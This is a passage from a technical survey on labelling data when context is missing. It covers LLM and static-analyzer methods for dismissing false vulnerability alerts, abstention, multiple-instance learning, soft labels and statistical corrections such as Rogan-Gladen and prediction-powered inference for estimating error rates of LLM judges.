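In ChainVul's tests too, finding the relevant code was not the agents' main difficulty. Hiding everything except that code improved their results only slightly. Even when they missed a vulnerability, they had opened 87% of the essential statements on average, compared with 96% when they found it. Many of their errors therefore resemble those of the LLM judges that barely used the user profiles they were given.

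### Using context to dismiss alerts

Context can also help separate a static analyzer's real findings from its false alarms. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2025) reconstructs the data-flow path behind each CodeQL alert, including the code between its steps, and uses a language model to decide whether the alert is false. The paper compares this method with a simpler prompt that shows five lines on either side of each step.

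F1 improved for nine of ten models on 58 alerts from real Java projects. GPT-5's score rose from 0.62 to 0.96, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.62 to 0.37. The published figures imply that GPT-5 dismissed 32 of the 35 false alarms and none of the 23 real vulnerabilities, while Gemini dismissed only eight false alarms. The small model gpt-oss-20b dismissed 33 false alarms but also five real vulnerabilities.

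The richer prompt also included a checklist and advice about each type of weakness, so the improvement can't be credited to context alone. Two projects produced 29 of the 35 false alarms and none of the real vulnerabilities, so the sample is less varied than one might expect from 58 alerts.

Dismissing an alert is harder to justify than confirming one, because a single run that triggers the error proves the bug is real, while dismissal requires evidence that no run can trigger it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces EVIDENT, which uses a language model to supply the context and a static analyzer to decide whether the alert can be dismissed. The model writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the conditions the flagged code expects and then calls that code. The analyzer, Frama-C/Eva, checks whether any values the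 inputs could take make the error possible.

The model could still write a wrong assumption into the harness. In one example from an Android sound driver, the code checks that a number is no greater than 16, then uses it to limit a loop that fills a 16-entry list. The check allows negative numbers. When the driver copies −4,294,967,279 into a smaller variable, the value becomes 17, and the loop writes past the end of the list. If the model assumed the input was between 0 and 16 and wrote that range into the harness, the analyzer would miss this error.

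EVIDENT requires numerical inputs to cover the full range of their type. It also checks that the harness doesn't narrow that range later, that the analysis reaches the flagged operation, and that it doesn't skip part of the reported path. If the harness leaves out a check that a caller performs, the analyzer will consider inputs that the real program would reject, which can preserve a false alarm but can't hide a bug.

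Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 alerts about Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. They compared it with BugLens, an earlier system that lets a language model decide, and with the coding agent Codex, which could search the complete source code. All the results in this table use GPT-5.5:

| Method | False alarms dismissed, of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
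| EVIDENT, with the model choosing inputs and no checks on the harness | 116 | 9 |
| EVIDENT, with the model making the final decision | 98 | 4 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, with instructions to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |

Restoring the context was not enough to make the verdicts safe to act on. Codex dismissed 18 real bugs even though it had access to all the code. GPT-5.5 dismissed four even with EVIDENT's harness and the analyzer's results, three of them because its reasoning about how C handles integers was wrong.

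BugLens is more accurate than EVIDENT, at 76.5% against 71.0%. But if dismissing a real bug is ten times worse than keeping a false alarm, BugLens has a weighted error total of 173, compared with 58 for EVIDENT.

EVIDENT dismissed no real bugs with any of the four language models tested. With only 40 bugs, though, a method that dismisses 7% of real bugs on average would still have about a 5% chance of dismissing none. The researchers also developed the harness checks on the same 200 alerts, using a different language model, so new alerts would be a fairer test. The checks catch common mistakes but don't prove that the harness preserves every way of triggering the bug.

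Incomplete context also explains many of the 58 false alarms that EVIDENT kept. In nine cases the harness lacked a caller's check, and in 21 its simplified versions of called functions left out important behavior. The analyzer's imprecision contributed to 22.

### Cost and stopping points

Adding callers or callees roughly doubled the average input for C functions, from 2,367 tokens to between 4,500 and 4,800. EVIDENT costs about $0.50 and takes ten minutes per alert, mostly for the static analysis. Checking all 200 alerts one after another would take about 33 hours, although the analyses can run in parallel. Codex cost $1.20 per alert.

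Adding more context doesn't determine where to stop, because every caller may have callers of its own. The root-cause chains stop at a function whose name makes its behavior clear, such as the standard memory function calloc. This saves a lot of text, but names can mislead even experts, as with the two OpenSSL functions called app_malloc.

Sometimes the code needed to label a function correctly isn't connected to that function. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini et al., 2026) gives an example from libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines. One function changes how long libvirt waits for a virtual machine to reply. It should refuse users who have read-only access but doesn't check for them, so such a user can set the wait to zero and disrupt the service. Every line of the function is correct, and the rule it breaks is visible in similar functions that do make the check but neither call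 it nor are called by it.

Antaeus adds the functions that the code calls directly to the prompt but goes no deeper, because longer prompts dilute the model's attention without guaranteeing that the important code is included. It also gives the model a summary of the project's purpose, protected resources and trust boundaries, and compares each suspected flaw with similar code in the project. It found 20 of 35 known flaws with Claude Opus 4.7 and 14 with GPT-5.4.

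Some context isn't in any repository. Galea Curmi and Wilde report that models tend to overstate a flaw's severity when they lack information about all the protections around it, and that maintainers may knowingly accept a risk. EVIDENT assumes that attackers control the users' inputs but haven't compromised the operating system's kernel. That assumption concerns how people will use the device, so it can't be checked in the code. A labeller can find libvirt's rule about read-only users in the source code, but not whether a particular company gives that access to people it doesn't trust.

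## Abstaining, relabelling and statistical correction

Often nobody can restore the context for every item, because a website has deleted the thread or experts have time to review only a few hundred functions. Dataset builders can still leave some labels undecided, replace verdicts with probabilities, or correct the totals without correcting each label.

### Leaving a label undecided

Risse and colleagues suggest that vulnerability detectors could abstain when a function doesn't contain enough information. They acknowledge a drawback: such a detector could report only flaws that are visible in the function itself. In their sample of 241 functions, it would have reported no flaws, because all 151 vulnerable functions depended on context. It would also have abstained on the 82 secure functions for which the researchers invented a harmful context. It would have given a verdict on only the remaining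 eight, and even those verdicts are uncertain, since failing to think of a harmful context doesn't prove that none exists.

Abstaining costs less if the labeller may answer whenever it is fairly sure. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$. If $p$ is the probability that the source is unsafe, the labeller should abstain when

$$\min(p,\, 1-p) > c.$$

In the earlier example, the three groups of excerpts have $p$ equal to 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9. If $c$ is 0.2, the labeller abstains only on the middle group, which makes up 30% of the excerpts. Its error rate on the rest is 5.7%, compared with 19% when it had to label everything.

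The labels that remain are no longer representative. The undecided middle group contains more than half of all the unsafe sources, so the unsafe share is 17% among the labelled excerpts but 27% overall. Deleting the undecided items therefore leads to underestimating the unsafe share and training classifiers only on easy cases. It is better to keep these items and mark them as undetermined, much as HaloGuard 2.0 keeps truncated responses in its training data but ignores the part with no label.

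### Stating the condition

An "undetermined" label discards whatever the labeller learned. Risse and colleagues therefore also suggest that a detector could state the condition under which a function is vulnerable, for example by writing a complete program that attackers could exploit because of that function. Someone could then compare the invented program with the real one. The TensorFlow Lite function would get the label "crashes if a caller passes zero for num_splits", which is correct whether or not any caller does. The mosquito comment would get the label "a threat if 'they' means people".

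CREED, the tool described earlier, describes such conditions in words. A working program is better evidence because people can run it and watch it fail. But nearly every function would get a condition, so the label is useful only if someone checks the condition or estimates how often it holds. A function may also be dangerous under several conditions, so ruling out the one on the label doesn't make it safe.

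### Learning about parts from a label on the whole

Many datasets have a reliable label for each source but none for its parts. Multiple-instance learning is a family of methods for training on such data. It treats the source as a "bag" and its parts as "instances". In the classical version, which *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) describes, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. If part $i$ is unsafe with probability $p_i$ and the parts are independent, then

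$$P(\text{source unsafe}) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i).$$

For three paragraphs with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training compares the result with the source's label and adjusts the scores of the parts. An "unsafe" label then requires only that at least one part be unsafe, so the method doesn't have to copy the label to a harmless opening. A "safe" label is much more informative because it implies that every part is safe.

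Independence is a poor assumption for text, where neighbouring words belong to the same thought. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested the formula by training systems to recognize speech sounds from recordings labelled with which sounds occurred, but not when. The error rate was 91.5% with the formula and 40.7% when the researchers used the highest score at any moment as the score for the whole recording.

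The formula failed partly because it combines many small probabilities into a large one. In one recording, a sound had a probability of about 0.02 at each of 130 moments, which gave 0.93 for the whole recording. Training therefore treated the recording as correctly labelled, even though the system hadn't found the sound anywhere. A chatbot response with hundreds of tokens could cause the same problem.

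Scoring a text by its highest-scoring part, as in multiple-instance learning, doesn't help when context can make an otherwise harmful part acceptable. Suppose a reply quotes an insult to condemn it, and a moderator correctly marks the reply safe. Training then treats every part of the reply as safe, including the insult, so the labeller learns to accept the same insult elsewhere.

The method also fails when parts are harmful only in combination. In the libgit2 example, neither function was vulnerable alone, so each should have a probability of zero, and the formula then gives the vulnerable program a probability of zero too. *Safe responses matter* (2026) uses a looser rule that treats a response as harmful if enough of its tokens show signs of harm. This suits harm that builds up gradually, but a count of suspicious tokens can't show whether two parts that are harmful only in combination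 occur together.

*Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies multiple instance learning to code, with each function as a bag and its statements as the instances. During training, the most suspicious statements in each function receive the function's label. Because a statement is often harmless by itself, the model processes the whole function before it scores any statement.

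That handles combinations within the function but not code elsewhere. In one of their examples, a program adds three months of sales and stores the total in a variable that usually can't hold a number above 32,767. Whether the total is too large depends on what another function, getMonthlySales, returns.

Some models don't follow the multiple-instance rule even when their designers intend them to. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) tested five popular neural networks on artificial data with an easy but misleading clue. All five could learn to treat a bag as positive unless something in it made it negative, which breaks the rule. In malware detection, such a model may let attackers hide a malicious file by adding harmless content to it.

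If context can cancel a label, a model must be able to learn that a caller's check can make a program safe. Researchers should therefore work out whether context can cancel their label before they choose a model.

### Labels that record a probability

A soft label is a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. If people read ten threads containing "they should all be wiped out" and find a threat in seven, the sentence gets a soft label of 0.7. Classifiers usually learn by minimizing a quantity called cross-entropy. For a soft label $q$ and a classifier's score $s$, it is

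$$-q \log s - (1-q)\log(1-s),$$

which is smallest when $s = q$. Training therefore moves the score towards 0.7 rather than towards a certainty that the sentence can't support.

Soft labels would suit the 2,707 function bodies that Zhang and Chen found labelled both vulnerable and not vulnerable. If a function is vulnerable in three of ten programs, a label of 0.3 records that proportion, which a single verdict would lose. Keeping all ten copies with their ordinary labels would have the same average effect on training, but dataset makers usually remove duplicates.

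The probability has to come from people or tools that had the context. Probabilities from the model being trained are also doubtful. Wei and colleagues prove that ADTGuard's adjusted labels are the best compromise between the original label and the detector's own estimate, under a standard measure of the distance between probabilities. The proof takes the detector's estimate as given, so it doesn't show that the detector located the risk correctly.

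A soft label is also specific to a particular mix of contexts. A sentence that is a threat in 70% of threads on a political forum might be a threat in 5% of threads on a gardening forum.

### Correcting the total

Sometimes people only need to know what share of a collection is unsafe. They can estimate this even if many of the labels are wrong. Suppose a labeller reads 10,000 new comments without their threads and flags 16% of them. In the worked example from the section on measurement, it had a recall of 0.75 and flagged 90 of 800 safe comments, which gives a specificity of 0.8875. (Specificity is the share of safe items that the labeller leaves unflagged.) If $\theta$ is the true unsafe share, the flagged share should be

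$$0.16 = 0.75\,\theta + 0.1125\,(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which its inventors published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.0475}{0.6375} \approx 0.075.$$

About 745 of the 10,000 comments, or 7.5%, are unsafe. The labeller flags 559 of these along with 1,041 safe comments, so the flagged share is 16%, more than twice the true share.

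Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for LLM judges and give a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In this example, the 95% margin is about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the flagged share itself. About 85% of the variance comes from estimating specificity, because most comments are safe and a small change in the false alarm rate affects thousands of them.

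The correction can also give an impossible answer. If the labeller had flagged only 10% of the comments, the formula would give −2%, because a false alarm rate of 11.25% should produce more flags than that even if every comment were safe. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates were below zero for a collection where the estimate of specificity depended on three human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero, which removes the impossible value but doesn't fix the error rates that produced it.

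Statistical correction can give imprecise estimates when a labeller has low recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that catches only about 20% of the defects in an AI agent's conversations. If the judge flags 10% of the agent's turns, the true share of defective turns could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's specificity. If it flags none, the correction can't put a useful upper limit on the true share.

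According to the paper, even the first range is only an illustration, because the 20% refers to kinds of failure while the flagged share is based on individual turns. The same mismatch arises when someone measures a judge's recall on complete responses and then applies it to excerpts.

### Labelling a random sample with the context

Prediction-powered inference estimates the labeller's average error directly, without separating recall from specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, calculate

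$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_j) - Y_j\bigr).$$

The first term is the flagged share among $N$ items that have only the labeller's verdict $f$. The second is the average difference between that verdict and the correct label $Y$ in a smaller sample of $n$ items. In the example, people might read 1,000 more comments from the new collection, each in its original thread. On average, they would judge 75 of these comments unsafe, while the labeller would flag 160. The estimate is therefore 16% minus 8.5 percentage points, or 7.5%.

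The automated labeller can be arbitrarily inaccurate, but in the basic method the smaller, human-labelled sample has to be drawn at random from the same collection. The people who label it also need to see the context, or the method will estimate how many comments look unsafe in isolation.

A refinement called PPI++ adds a multiplier $\lambda$ that controls how much the estimate relies on the labeller:

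$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(X_j)\right).$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the labeller. Researchers choose the value that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.3 in this example.

Design-based supervised learning allows people to check some kinds of items more often than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for social scientists who want to use labels from language models in statistical analyses. They replace each label with

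$$\tilde Y_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - g_i),$$

where $g_i$ is a predicted probability that item $i$ is unsafe, $\pi_i$ is the chance that someone checks it, and $R_i$ is 1 if they do and 0 if not.

Suppose a flagged comment has a 0.35 predicted probability of being unsafe and a one in four chance of being checked. If nobody checks it, its value is 0.35. If someone checks it and finds it unsafe, its value is 0.35 + 0.65/0.25 = 2.95. The average over many random draws is then (0.75 × 0.35) + (0.25 × 2.95) = 1, the correct label for an unsafe comment. The same calculation gives 0 for a safe one. The method works even if the predictions are poor, but researchers must know every item's chance of being checked, and no item's chance can be zero.

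The next table gives approximate 95% margins for the example, with 1,000 comments that people read in their threads and 10,000 that they didn't:

| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Count the unsafe comments in the sample and ignore the labeller | ±1.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the sample | ±3.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.2 |
| PPI++ | ±1.5 |
| Design-based supervised learning, checking 400 flagged and 600 unflagged comments | ±1.3 |

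Prediction-powered inference and the Rogan-Gladen formula are both less precise here than ignoring the labeller. Prediction-powered inference is imprecise because the labeller is wrong about 12% of the comments while only 7.5% are unsafe, so its errors vary more than the quantity people want to estimate. The Rogan-Gladen formula is even less precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the formula always has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference in large random samples with an imperfect judge.

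Tests on real data also show that a weak labeller adds little to a small set of correct labels. Egami and colleagues estimated how common various categories were in 17 datasets, using 100 correct labels and the language model flan-ul2. On a toxicity dataset, where the model was right 57% of the time, the share estimated from its uncorrected labels was off by 35 percentage points. Their method removed this bias, but its typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 from the 100 correct labels alone. On a misinformation dataset, where the model was right 78% of the time, adding its labels reduced the typical error from 5.0 points to 4.3.

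Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate than spending the same effort on human labels alone. If the judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the items are positive. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark where people choose the better of two responses, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

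### When the error rates change

The Rogan-Gladen formula has the advantage of being able to reuse old human labels. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of unsafe items in the human-labelled sample differs from the share in the new collection. The Rogan-Gladen estimate remains unbiased as long as the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because the same judge labels both sets with the same instructions.

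It is less reasonable when the labeller lacks context. A labeller that reads comments without their threads wrongly flags alarming comments that the threads would show to be harmless, and such comments are more common on some forums than on others. If friends on the new forum joke more roughly, specificity might be 85% instead of 88.75%. A flagged share of 16% would then imply a true share of 1.7% instead of 7.5%.

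*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's verdicts with reused error rates can make a comparison less accurate. The study compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased this false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

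The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, which is recall plus specificity minus 1 and equals 0 when the verdicts carry no information. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so such small values magnify any mistake in the error rates. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for every model and making weaker claims when it is low or varies between models.

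None of these methods corrects individual labels. In the worked example, the estimate of 7.5% can be exactly right while 1,041 harmless comments remain flagged and 186 unsafe ones unflagged. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 24 errors, but eight in one direction cancelled eight in the other, so its overall rate was off by only four percentage points. An overall rate this accurate is good enough for a report on the whole collection, but not for deciding whether to remove someone's comment.

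### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a static analyzer examined 20,000 functions one at a time for a dataset and flagged 3,200 of them (16%), with the same error rates as the labeller above. The person building the dataset can pay for 150 hours of expert work. Risse and colleagues needed more than 150 hours to check 300 functions against their repairs, so 300 is a realistic limit.

The builder would do better to review 120 flagged and 180 unflagged functions, chosen at random, than to review only flagged ones. If the builder records each function's chance of selection, which is 3.75% for flagged functions and 1.07% for the others, design-based supervised learning can estimate the vulnerable share to within about 2.3 percentage points. Counting the vulnerable functions in a simple random sample of 300 would give an estimate to within 3.0 points. Reviewing only flagged functions would correct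 fewer than a tenth of their labels and reveal nothing about the flaws the analyzer missed.

The experts would probably find about 42 vulnerable functions among the 120 flagged ones and four among the 180 unflagged ones, so the builder could give the remaining flagged functions a soft label of 0.35 and the remaining unflagged ones 0.02. Users who need verdicts should treat the flagged functions as undetermined. They could treat the unflagged ones as safe and be wrong about 2% of the time, but this group contains a quarter of all the vulnerable functions.

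The 300 checked functions can also serve as a test set. The experts already have to work out what each verdict depends on, so writing down the condition takes little extra work.

This plan isn't enough to train a detector that gives a reliable verdict on every function, because the soft labels only distinguish flagged functions from unflagged ones. The builder would do better to restore the context automatically. Zhang and Chen's AI agent cost less than $2 per label, and at that price auditing all 3,200 flagged functions would cost about $5,400. Their agent had a repair to guide its search and still left 22% of the labels undecided, so it would probably settle fewer cases here without one. The builder could use the experts' 120 flagged functions to check how often the agent's decisions were right.
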